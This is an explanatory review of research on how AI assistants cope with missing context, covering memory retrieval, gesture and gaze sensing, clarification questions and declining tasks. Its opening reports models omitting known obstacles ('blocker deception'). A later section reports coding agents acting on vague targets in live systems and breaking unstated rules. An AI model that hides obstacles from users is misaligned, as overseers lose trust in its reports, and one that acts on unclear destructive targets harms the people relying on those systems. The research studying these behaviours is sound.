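OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

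This failure differs from answering questions about a missing chart, where the model may not have detected that anything was wrong. Here the models left out obstacles they knew about, according to the summary of the safety report that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", and the word "deception" seems more justified here than for the charts. The effect of the Codex instructions is encouraging, since adding instructions is much cheaper than retraining a model. But developers who use the same models in their own software may have to write such instructions themselves.

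### Deciding whether to look

The *RealCompanion* study suggests that searching an assistant's records before every reply would usually be unnecessary and sometimes harmful, although it could prevent some of these problems. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40 (3.4 percent) depended on anything outside the current thread. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the checking process could remove such cases but not add them. Colleagues working on a project probably refer back more often than people chatting to a companion.

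The few messages that need earlier material are hard to recognise. Behnam and colleagues tested a model that used each message and the three before it to predict whether the reply needed anything earlier. Given one message that did and one that didn't, the model would rank them correctly about 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. At the threshold they used, it caught 6 of the 40 messages that needed earlier material and raised 40 false alarms.

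Questions that researchers write for a test are easier. Another detector, which also saw three search results, scored about 80 percent on them by the same measure. A test question tends to share words with the passage that answers it, while a message like "it happened again" may share none with the passage it refers to. Memory tests built from researchers' questions therefore probably make deciding whether to look back seem easier than it is.

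The researchers then tested how a model handles old messages that it doesn't need. They used new messages that opened a session or referred to nothing earlier, and counted how often the reply wrongly brought up the past. The rate was 0 percent when the model received no earlier messages, 29.2 percent when it received earlier messages selected based on the new message, and 60.8 percent when it received ten earlier messages chosen without regard to the new one.

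The 0 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with no history can only bring something up by inventing a memory. The 60.8 percent is more worrying, because the model seems to have treated the presence of old messages as a sign that they mattered, much as models in Asadi and colleagues' tests took a false attachment count as a sign that there was an image.

When the researchers labeled the same ten search results "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", the model used them 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when the reply needed nothing from the past. Developers who paste search results under a heading like "memories" may therefore encourage false recall.

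Irrelevant search results also took up space that recent messages could have used better. The replies were scored from 0 to 2 on how well their content matched a reference reply:

| What the model received with the new message | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.43 |
| Ten messages found by keyword search | 1.43 |
| The ten preceding messages | 1.63 |
| The messages recorded as relevant | 1.76 |

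On average, the keyword search did no better than sending nothing. But on 167 items where the reference reply depended on earlier messages, supplying the relevant ones instead of the last three raised the score by 0.455.

One model wrote the replies behind these figures, and it received only the first 220 characters of each message. Two of the ten people account for 73 percent of the messages, and language models did much of the labelling and scoring. The exact rates may not carry over to other products, but the meeting assistant could run the same risk. If it receives ten random excerpts from Tuesday, and one mentions moving the pilot, it may write "Move the pilot before the security review, as agreed on Tuesday", and the mention of Tuesday would make the guess look well sourced.

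### Searching for what is missing

Ordinary search finds text that resembles the query. This doesn't suit a missing referent, because "move this one before that one" may have hardly any words in common with the discussion that explains it. In *Don't Scroll Back* (August 2026), Min and Song try to search for what the recent conversation leaves out. Their task is to summarise about five minutes of an ongoing chat so that the summary makes sense by itself. The earlier history can be as long as 160,000 tokens, but the system may add only about 1,000 tokens of it.

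They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- A referential gap is a missing referent, as when somebody writes "this one" and the thing it refers to came up an hour ago.
- An attribute gap is a missing fact about something the system can identify. "Keep the review at its usual length" leaves one if the usual length came up earlier.
- A relational gap is a missing connection, such as the reason for a decision. "So we'll have to delay the launch" leaves one if the reason isn't in the recent messages.

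About a third of the gaps in the benchmark were referential, a little over half were attribute gaps, and 13 percent were relational. So a system that handled every pronoun perfectly would still leave most of the gaps unfilled. The shares are approximate because the benchmark records at most one gap per message.

Min and Song's method, Remember, works in four steps:

1. A small language model picks out the important messages that can't be understood without the history.
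2. For each one, it writes a search query describing what information is missing, without guessing the answer.
3. The system searches the history by keyword and by meaning.
4. It keeps the most relevant messages for each gap in turn, until it runs out of space.

The table shows how often the summaries filled each kind of gap. "Ordinary search" combines the same two types of search but uses the recent conversation itself as the query.

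| Gap | Ordinary search | Remember | Whole history | Exactly the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | 46.3% | 57.2% | 35.7% | 80.3% |
| Attribute | 34.5% | 46.8% | 37.1% | 73.7% |
| Relational | 25.7% | 52.2% | 21.5% | 73.0% |

Min and Song's method helped most with relational gaps, roughly doubling the share filled. That makes sense, because the reason for a decision is often worded quite differently from the decision itself. Searching the history takes about four seconds, compared with under one second for ordinary search, but the delay seems acceptable for a summary that people read later.

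For referential and relational gaps, supplying the whole history worked less well than ordinary search. It also made the summaries cover less of the recent messages. When the history was longer than 64,000 tokens, the summaries included 13 percent of the important recent content, compared with 65 percent when the model had no history.

The models that wrote the summaries had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones should do much better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on a test of finding particular passages in inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens. But the prompt in such a test specifies what to find. Someone who asks for a summary of the last five minutes doesn't list what needs explaining, so the model has to identify it first.

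Min and Song's benchmark has the same limitation as the GitHub benchmark. It counts a gap only if something in the history can fill it, so a summary gets no credit for pointing out that a referent isn't in the record. If the team settled Tuesday's question in the corridor, searching the chat won't find the answer, no matter how well the system describes what is missing.

Finding the evidence isn't always enough. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right messages, the summaries left between a fifth and just over a quarter of the gaps unfilled.

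## How much does it help to give the model the missing channel?

Long before language models existed, computers could work out what "this" and "there" meant if they could measure where the user was pointing. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a system at MIT in which the user sat facing a wall-sized screen, wore a small position sensor on one wrist, and moved simple shapes around by speaking and pointing. A white cross on the screen showed where the user was pointing.

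The system used timing to connect the words to the gestures. For "Put that there", it worked roughly like this:

1. The word "put" called up a command that needed an object and a destination.
2. The system took the position of the cross when the user said "that", and selected the shape at that position.
3. It took the position again when the user said "there", and used it as the destination.
4. It moved the shape.

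Bolt describes the spoken "there" as "functionally a 'when'", because it tells the system when to read the position the user is pointing to. The user could pause before saying "there" and didn't need to know what the shape was called. Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen write in *Put-that-there* that the system could ask aloud about ambiguous input.

This was easier than what a model with a camera has to do. The sensor measured the pointing directly, and the system had the position of every shape because it had drawn them all. A model given video has to find the hand, work out its direction and recognise what it is pointing at.

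### A scribe with a camera

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (February 2026) measured how much a camera helps an ambient scribe. Ten pharmacists acted out 110 interviews in pairs about the medicines a patient was taking. The one playing the pharmacist wore smart glasses that recorded video and sound.

The researchers used ten of the recordings to refine their instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then ran it on the other 100, once with the video and once with the sound alone. A pharmacist had written reference notes from the videos, and a second had checked them. The comparison covered 2,160 data points.

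| Information | Correct with video | Correct with sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name, date of birth and allergies | 96% | 91% |
| Name of the medicine | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes | 98% | 99% |
| All data points | 98% | 81% |

About 70 percent of the overall difference comes from strength and form, such as "5 mg tablet", which are printed on the box and which people have little reason to read aloud. Without that row, the scores would be 98 and 92 percent. Video made no difference to the score for the reason for taking a medicine, which people normally have to say. So a camera's benefit depends on how much of the necessary information is visible but unspoken.

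Omissions fell from 358 with sound alone to 10 with video. Wrong entries fell from 52 to 36, but that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.063).

With sound alone, the model mostly recorded details as missing instead of inventing them. This is much better than describing an X-ray that isn't there, but the task was also easier in one respect. The model still had the conversation, and its form had a separate field for each detail, so it could leave one blank and complete the rest.

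Adding the camera also raised the share of errors that were wrong entries, from 13 percent with sound alone to 78 percent with video. In one case, the model recorded a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg. A wrong strength is harder for a pharmacist to notice than a blank field because it looks just like a correct entry. The scribe also supplied still images of the labels and a transcript for checking, and these were enough to fill all ten omissions.

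The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sound-only version, because Menz and colleagues had refined the instructions using only video. Separate tuning might have raised its score, but it couldn't have recovered a strength that nobody mentioned. Good lighting, quiet rooms and newly printed labels also favoured the camera.

The trial is strong evidence that a camera helps when the missing information is printed on an object, but much weaker evidence that it helps with gestures. The model can read a label from a single clear image, but to understand "it hurts here," it has to work out which part of the knee a hand is pressing.

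### Can models follow a pointing finger?

Models are still much worse than people at working out what somebody is pointing at. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* with images from the pointing person's point of view, some simulated and some from volunteers wearing smart glasses. The questions used phrases like "this" or "that thing over there". People scored 95.9 percent. The best model without extra training, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7 percent, and random guessing on the questions with fixed options would score about 30 percent.

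The researchers examined 400 wrong answers from two models. The most common mistakes were choosing an object right next to the finger and ignoring the gesture to choose something more eye-catching. In one photograph, a user points at a white jacket, but perspective makes the fingertip appear closer to a brown one. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B both got it wrong, but Qwen3-VL-8B got it right after extra training on simulated images. The model has to follow the line of the finger into the scene, much as McGinn's rule for "that F" requires.

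Extra training on simulated images raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 58.3 to 82.2 percent on new simulated images, but only from 64.3 to 71.8 percent on real photographs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0 percent on the real photographs with no extra training.

Measuring the hand separately, as Bolt's system did, also seems to help. In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the positions of 21 points on the hand in each video frame, and trained a model to take these positions as an additional input. On questions about which object the user was pointing at, ordinary training raised InternVL3-8B's score from 66.1 to 68.5 percent, while training with the hand positions raised it to 75.0 percent. On the full set of questions, which also covered counting, colours and the order of several gestures, GPT-5 scored 62.6 percent, and a model larger than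 InternVL3-8B scored 68.1 percent with hand positions.

The meeting sentence is harder than most of these questions, because it requires matching two phrases with two gestures. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with the Eyes*, tested this with 811 short clips in which one person instructs another, for example by pointing twice while saying "Put this in front of this". For each referent, the model had to:

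- choose the right option from a list of six to eight
- mark its position in the last frame
- give a time that fell within the gesture.

People got the option, position and time all right for 96.9 percent of referents, and Gemini 3 Pro did for 17.0 percent. The strict scoring explains part of this gap. Gemini 3 Pro chose the right option 63.9 percent of the time, and an assistant writing action items may not need the exact position or time. But it did much worse when an instruction had more than one referent. It got everything right for 29.2 percent of instructions with one referent, like "Take this", and for 1.8 percent of those with two.

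Part of the difficulty was how the model received the recording. In another test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the video file with timestamped still frames and a corrected transcript that gave the time of each word. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 17.0 to 42.9 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 7.0 to 48.1 percent. Some of this improvement is due to the scoring, because a model that has to give a time in milliseconds benefits from seeing the times. Still, developers can try this without retraining the model.

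Nearly all the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But even much better models could still make many mistakes, especially when one sentence comes with two gestures.

### Glances and descriptive gestures

A glance can show who a speaker means by "you", but models have trouble following people's eyes. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested models on 1,360 images and found that they consistently judged gaze by which way the head was turned. If a speaker faces the screen but glances at a colleague while saying "you", such a model would probably miss the glance. *VL4Gaze* (2025) found that without training for the task, even large models couldn't reliably tell what people were looking at.

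*Eyes on VLM* (2026) found that recognising that two people were looking at each other was easier than recognising that several people were looking at the same thing. The harder case matters more for common ground, which in the meeting came from everyone watching the speaker point at the slide.

People also use their hands to describe things, for example by drawing a circle in the air. Ghaleb, Khaertdinov and colleagues (2025), in *I see what you mean*, studied pairs of Dutch speakers discussing 16 unfamiliar objects that had no names. Their models identified what the speaker meant better from gestures and speech together than from speech alone. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) found that gestures helped a model most when its predictions from the words were least certain.

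A gesture can also show how to do something, as *Just Like This* (2026) emphasises. If a physiotherapist says "lift your arm like this", recording what the hand points at would miss the instruction.

### Recording the pointer

When people discuss something on a shared screen, software can record the pointer itself, so that no model has to interpret a picture of a hand. Han and Isaacs (2024), in *A Deixis-Centered Approach for Documenting Remote Synchronous Communication around Data Visualizations*, built a system that does this for online meetings about charts. It handles a gesture with the on-screen laser pointer as follows:

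1. It records the path of the pointer, with times, along with the sound.
2. It matches each gesture with the sentence that the same person was saying at that moment. Gestures by anyone else are dropped, because people often doodle while listening.
3. A language model chooses the words that the gesture goes with, such as "this cluster".
4. The finished notes link those words to the chart, and moving the mouse over them replays the gesture.

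These notes are more useful than a court reporter's "(indicating)" because they show where the speaker pointed. The system also doesn't have to guess exactly which points the speaker circled. This is an advantage because the people Han and Isaacs studied used the laser pointer imprecisely and relied on their words to make their meaning clear.

The researchers tested the system with 18 graduate students in pairs. Most preferred the notes to a video recording or a plain transcript, although ten noticed errors in the transcript or the minutes and three thought the system had linked some gestures to the wrong words. The researchers didn't measure whether the notes helped the students identify more referents.

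An assistant that writes action items also needs to put the referent into words. This is easier when the software has a name for everything on display, as in virtual reality. In *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context*, Bovo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2025) recorded six pairs of people discussing the design of a virtual apartment. Their system added notes to the transcript, such as "[P1 was pointing at the sofa]". With these notes, GPT-4 was 26.5 percent more accurate at working out what people meant than with speech alone.

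Pointing was a much better guide than gaze. The researchers estimate that the object a speaker pointed at was the one they meant 93 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 77 percent for the object they looked at. But speakers pointed during fewer than half of their unclear references, so the system often had to rely on gaze.

Notes about gaze sometimes misled GPT-4. One participant said "I got a lot of time picking on it", meaning the design of the kitchen, while the other was looking at a lamp. With the gaze note, GPT-4 answered that "it" was the lamp. From the speech alone, it had answered "the apartment", which was also wrong but closer. A note about gaze should therefore count as weak evidence, even though it looks as definite in the transcript as a note about pointing.

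For the project meeting, recording the pointer would probably work better than filming the room. If the speaker used an on-screen pointer and the slide software detected which items were under it, the transcript could name both. This wouldn't help if the speaker pointed at the screen by hand.

### What sensors still miss

A camera helps only if the hand and the object are both in view. A laptop camera usually shows the speaker's face and not the slide. Smart glasses show roughly what the wearer is facing, so they could miss a patient pointing at a knee while the doctor looks at a computer. In the medicines trial, accuracy for strength and form ranged from 86 to 100 percent between pharmacists. Menz and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because some pharmacists showed the boxes more clearly. If it was, doctors may just swap the extra work of describing things aloud for the extra work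 of holding them up to the camera.

Small timing errors can also matter. People often say the words that go with a descriptive gesture a few hundred milliseconds before or after making it, so Ghaleb and colleagues gave their models two seconds of speech for each one-second gesture. That is sensible for a single gesture, but "this one before that one" takes only about a second to say. If a system matched the two phrases with the wrong gestures, it would reverse the order of the items, and the action item would still look reasonable.

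Video is also more intrusive than sound. Menz and colleagues warn that patients may feel uncomfortable or withhold sensitive information, and that clinics will need to involve them in deciding how to ask for consent. They suggest taking still images of the relevant items instead of filming continuously. This should work well for medicine labels but may be less suitable for gestures. When Choi and colleagues gave two models only the frames in which the pointing was clearest, accuracy at identifying the object fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. For meetings, a recorded pointer avoids much of this intrusion because it doesn't show anyone's face or home.

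No sensor can supply a referent from people's shared past. People who know each other well may not gesture at all, and Han and Isaacs acknowledge that their system can't document what speakers don't express. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, argues that these devices need a memory of earlier experiences as well as a view of the current scene. But that memory would only contain what the device was there to record. A perfect recording of the project meeting would show which two items the speaker pointed at, but not what the team agreed on Tuesday.

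## When should a model ask, state an assumption or decline?

If nobody recorded what the team agreed on Tuesday, the assistant can't look it up. It can guess, ask, or leave the action item out. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and on what happens if it is wrong.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked through a similar choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details. The expected value of acting is:

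*p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user doesn't)

Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants an appointment, because the question takes up their attention, but it is usually better if they don't. So as the probability *p* that the user wants one rises, the best option changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. The two thresholds depend on the situation. Someone concentrating on other work will be more annoyed by an unwanted calendar window, so *p* should be higher before the program opens one.

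### The cost of each option

The same reasoning works for a missing referent. Let *p* be the chance that the system's best guess is right, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of asking. Suppose also that users catch 80 percent of the wrong guesses that the system tells them about, and that each of these costs 3 to repair. The average costs are then:

- Silent guess: (1 − *p*) × *L*
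- Stated assumption: (1 − *p*) × (0.2 × *L* + 0.8 × 3)
- Clarification question: *c*

The table uses *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 2. The figures are made up, but *c* and *L* could be minutes of somebody's time. An *L* of 100 might mean that a colleague spends most of a morning on the wrong item, and an *L* of 5 might mean that a line in the meeting notes briefly confuses a reader.

| Response | *L* = 100 | *L* = 5 |
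|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | 10 | 0.5 |
| Stated assumption | 2.24 | 0.34 |
| Clarification question | 2 | 2 |

When *L* is 100, asking has the lowest expected loss unless the guess is more than about 91 percent likely to be right. When *L* is 5, asking has the lowest expected loss only if that chance is below about 41 percent.

A stated assumption does better than a silent guess in both columns, partly because the calculation leaves out the effort of reading the extra sentence. If that effort counts as 0.2, the silent guess does slightly better when *L* is 5. The 80 percent figure matters much more, because a stated assumption that nobody checks does no better than a silent guess.

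The model also assumes that every question gets a quick, correct answer, that the system understands the answer, and that nobody catches a silent error. It treats each reference separately, although one question can often settle several.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of calculation during a conversation:

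1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a weight.
2. The assistant drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers under these hypotheses, and estimates how much better its response would be.
3. If the user can correct it afterwards, it also simulates acting now and receiving a correction.
4. It subtracts the costs and takes the better option.

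In a test of household planning with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of their preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarification questions satisfied 44 percent, although it asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often determined that asking had no advantage over acting. The human builders in Minecraft seemed to assume the same. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason.

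### When the right candidate may not be in the input

A missing referent makes *p* hard to estimate, because ranking the items in a transcript doesn't show whether the speaker meant any of them. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that "this one" refers to something in the transcript, and the assistant is 90 percent sure that, if it does, it refers to the pilot. Then *p* is 0.09. Even when *L* is 5, the expected loss is 4.55 for a silent guess, 3.09 for a stated assumption and 2 for a question. A model that used 0.9 for *p* would calculate an expected loss of 0.34 for a stated assumption and choose that instead of asking.

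The assistant has little to base that 10 percent on, apart from hints in the wording. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method doesn't avoid the problem, because a language model derives the hypotheses from the conversation. If they are all about items in the transcript, the simulated answers will be too. One remedy might be to always include the hypothesis that the speaker meant something the system hasn't seen.

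### What agents do when information is missing

Some agents take little account of *L*. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of task in running and updating software, such as deleting old branches of code. They kept the task the same but varied the instructions, so that some named the exact target and others used a phrase like "the old one" when several things fitted.

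The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would have been contained and 64.0 percent when it would have affected a shared or live system. When they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 percent of runs with the most precise targets and 8.6 percent with the vaguest. The researchers had turned off the usual permission requests, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so current agents may be more careful.

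The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that can see several possible branches can easily ask which one the user means. This applies to ambiguous references, but an agent with a missing referent has no such options to offer. The surrounding software also affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs inside Codex but only 10.5 percent inside OpenCode, another coding tool.

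In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ambiguous with missing information. They started with 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees) in 20,160 runs. With full information, the agents succeeded 76.5 percent of the time.

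| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing | Estimated success if users had answered (ambiguous) | Estimated success if users had answered (missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 3.2% |

Missing context is the closest of these to a missing referent. Nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked one, the researchers scored the run using the same agent's success rate on the same task with full information. This is optimistic, because a real answer may be incomplete.

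Even so, the estimate for missing context is 47 points below the result with full information. That whole gap comes from runs in which the agent didn't ask anything, because of how Huang and colleagues calculated the estimate. Agents asked in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of the runs with unclear information with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 percent with the fourth.

The zero for missing constraints is partly due to the scoring. Agents completed 77.5 percent of these tasks but broke rules nobody had told them about. Counting this as failure seems harsh, but a person in the same position could do the same damage. Like "the plan" in a transcript, an unstated rule leaves nothing in the text to prompt a question.

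Asking can help agents a great deal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each originally worth at least $4,000, and gave models an incomplete request.

| Model | Jobs passed without asking | After asking the client | With full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

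The instructions told the models to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The "client" was another language model that had the complete requirements, and a separate model checked its replies. Real clients are less patient and sometimes don't know the answer. Even with this ideal client, asking closed only 62 percent of the gap for one model and 52 percent for the other.

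A model may still misunderstand the answer it gets. When Li and colleagues later asked nine models about requirements that the client had fully explained, each model got between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of them wrong.

### Training a model to ask

Vision-language models could also gain from knowing what users leave out. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" They paired each with a rewrite that spelled out what the user had left unsaid. GPT-5 scored 48.0 percent on the originals and 57.6 percent on the rewrites, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2 to 43.0 percent.

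A question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing specific to search for, and web search didn't make up for the missing details. With search, GPT-5 scored 55.6 percent on the original questions, which was lower than its score on the rewritten questions without search.

These gains may overstate what a clarification question would achieve. The model that rewrote the questions could search the web and describe the picture, so it sometimes did part of the work of answering. For example, it turned a question about "those 3 baby dragons" into one that named the video game and the character who sets the task. A player could probably supply the name of the game, but someone with a broken ceiling fitting may not know what it is called. The gains were also smaller, at 3.2 to 6.6 points, in a pilot with 100 English questions.

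Cao, Wen and Wang (*Clarify or Answer*, 2026) trained small vision-language models to ask for missing facts. One of their questions is whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year. The picture may show the season, but the answer also depends on where it was taken. The dataset has 266 questions like this, each lacking one fact, and 266 contrast questions that need no clarification.

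The system makes two separate decisions. A "controller" learns from both sets whether to ask, and another component learns from the first set what to ask. In training, each question it writes can earn points in five ways:

- 0.5 for having fewer than 50 words and ending with a question mark
- up to 0.3 for wording that suits the type of missing fact, such as "which country"
- 0.5 if the reply changes the model's final answer
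- up to 0.3 for not just repeating the user's question
- up to 1 for resembling a reference question that a person has approved.

The first four can also subtract points. The third rewards any change to the answer, so a question that led the model from a right answer to a wrong one could still earn points.

On a separate set of questions from ClearVQA, an earlier benchmark, this training raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 8.3 to 34.5 percent. Always asking gave 20.5 percent. A controller that was always right about when to ask would have given 41.8 percent, so the model would still have gotten more than half the answers wrong.

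The controller was right 70.2 percent of the time on the researchers' own test questions, but only 53.0 percent on ClearVQA, where random guessing would give 50. Better decisions about when to ask therefore probably don't explain the whole advantage over always asking.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o played the user. It saw the picture and made up a plausible reply, whereas a real user would know the fact or know that they didn't. GPT-4o also judged the final answers. A model can also ask a reasonable question and still not get the information it needs. In one example, a user said they were driving in the left lane and asked whether this was allowed. The answer depends on the country, but the trained model asked whether the road was one-way or two-way, and then answered wrongly.

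In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) created ClearVQA by making clear questions about pictures unclear. They removed details that identified the referent, obscured what the user wanted to know, or introduced a spelling mistake. They then trained LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, to ask about unclear questions and answer clear ones directly. The larger version's score on unclear questions rose from 31.9 to 37.9 percent. When it asked for clarification, the question was unclear 94 percent of the time, but it failed to ask about 46 percent of the unclear questions.

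GPT-4 played the user here too and could reply only "yes" or "no", so the model had to suggest a candidate, with questions such as "Are you referring to the pizza?" This works only if the referent is in the picture, because otherwise every reply will be "no". After three unsuccessful turns, the system discarded the exchange and answered anyway, so if the referent were missing, it would be guessing without telling the user.

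### What questions cost the user

Unlike simulated users, real users get tired of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this burden in customer-service tasks. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, such as asking customers to confirm their only order.

With no limit, the eight models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to one, two or three questions reduced the burden on users by 36 to 73 percent, and the models kept 86 to 94 percent of their task scores. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a few questions, and models that asked more didn't necessarily gain more.

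When annotators compared two conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75 percent of the time. But they were reading somebody else's conversation, which is less annoying than being interrupted. The users in the tasks were simulated, so the study can't show when a real customer would give up.

People may like being asked, but this has a drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half went straight to the recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One recommended lock, for example, would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one.

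People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they reviewed each recommendation for an average of 55.0 seconds, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52 percent of the flawed recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 percent.

Part of this difference may be harmless. The assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations, so they had fewer reasons to request changes. People who were asked questions named the error in 30 percent of the flawed recommendations, compared with 38 percent for those who weren't, but the gap wasn't statistically significant.

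Stronger evidence comes from the people who answered questions. They named only 23 percent of the errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, but 37 percent of the errors in the other parts. A question about one detail may make people assume that the assistant has got the related details right.

This can change which option has the lower expected loss. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of some other error in the output, with a loss of 100 if nobody catches it, and that answering a question makes the user 8 percentage points less likely to notice it. The expected loss from asking then rises by 0.4, from 2 to 2.4, which is more than the 2.24 from stating an assumption.

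Asking too many questions may also make the answers less reliable. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those actions may have been fine, but Anthropic worries about "approval fatigue". If people say yes without reading, their approval is poor evidence that the agent has chosen the right target.

### What a good question looks like

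Zhang and colleagues consider a question valuable only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can provide it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, also examines which questions users can answer, separately from which information helps most.

When the referent is missing, the wording matters too. If the assistant asks "Did you mean the pilot or the security review?" and the answer is neither, a busy speaker might still pick the closer of the two, or assume that the assistant had seen the slide. Since the model can't list candidates it never saw, it should name the source it is missing and ask for a description or for the item itself:

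> I only have the transcript, not the slides. Which two items did you mean by "Move this one before that one"? Their names are enough, or you can send the slide and tell me which two.

In its question, the assistant quotes the words that caused the problem, because the speaker may have forgotten them by the time the question arrives. It also explains why it is asking, so the speaker knows not to reply "the one on the left". It asks the speaker to name the items or send the slide, though the slide alone wouldn't be enough if it shows nine items.

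The assistant doesn't mention pointing in its question, because it can only infer the pointing from the wording. It also leaves out Tuesday's agreement, because once it knows the items and their order, it can probably write the action item without knowing what else the team agreed. A second question about Tuesday would take up the speaker's time and might not change the result.

If the assistant has good reason to suspect a particular item, it can name that item in its question, as people often do when they check a guess. But the question should allow for a different answer, as in "Was this the pilot, or something else on the slide?" The assistant should also ask someone who knows the answer. A colleague who missed the meeting can only guess, and the assistant might mistake that guess for a fact.

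### When declining is better

Declining also causes a loss, because somebody has to do the work later or go without it. Suppose this loss is 4, and nobody is available to answer a question or check an assumption. If *p* is 0.9 and *L* is 100, guessing has an expected loss of 10 whether or not the system states its assumption, so declining is better. If *L* is 5, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.5, and declining would be too cautious.

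Sometimes declining is better even when the user is there to answer questions, because the user can't supply what is missing. If an X-ray fails to upload, the system should ask for the file. If the patient no longer has it, the system should decline to give a diagnosis, because a description can't replace the X-ray and a diagnosis based on a description would misleadingly appear to come from the image.

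An agent should also decline if an action can't be undone and the user's answer still leaves more than one possible target. Asking again may help, but Cao and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the first question, and that further questions sometimes made the results worse.

The system can sometimes do part of a task instead of declining all of it. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain. If LookOut could tell that an email was about a meeting next week but not which day, it opened the calendar at that week and let the user choose. The assistant could likewise write every action item except the one it can't complete.

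A system that declines all or part of a task should tell the user what it is missing. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents explicitly refused in at most 2.5 percent of runs. More often, they stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run without asking for what they needed.

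## How should a model mark a gap when nobody is there to answer?

An AI system often writes minutes, clinical notes or translations after the people involved have left, or passes its output to a program that can't answer questions. It can still put a gap mark in the output, so that whoever uses it later can see what is missing. This takes four steps:

1. Find expressions that may refer to something outside the text.
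2. Check whether the text settles what they refer to.
3. Decide whether the missing detail matters to the reader.
4. Write the mark.

### Finding the expressions

A model can do the first step from words alone, at least in some settings. In June 2025, Willemsen and Skantze trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to copy each message in a dialogue and put markers around any phrase that referred to a picture. The software let the model produce only the next piece of the original message or a marker, so it couldn't change the wording.

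The dialogues came from two tasks. In one, two people agreed on a ranking of nine pictures. In the other, they worked out which pictures they had in common. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall if the model misses phrases or marks the wrong ones. A phrase counted only if the model marked its start and end exactly.

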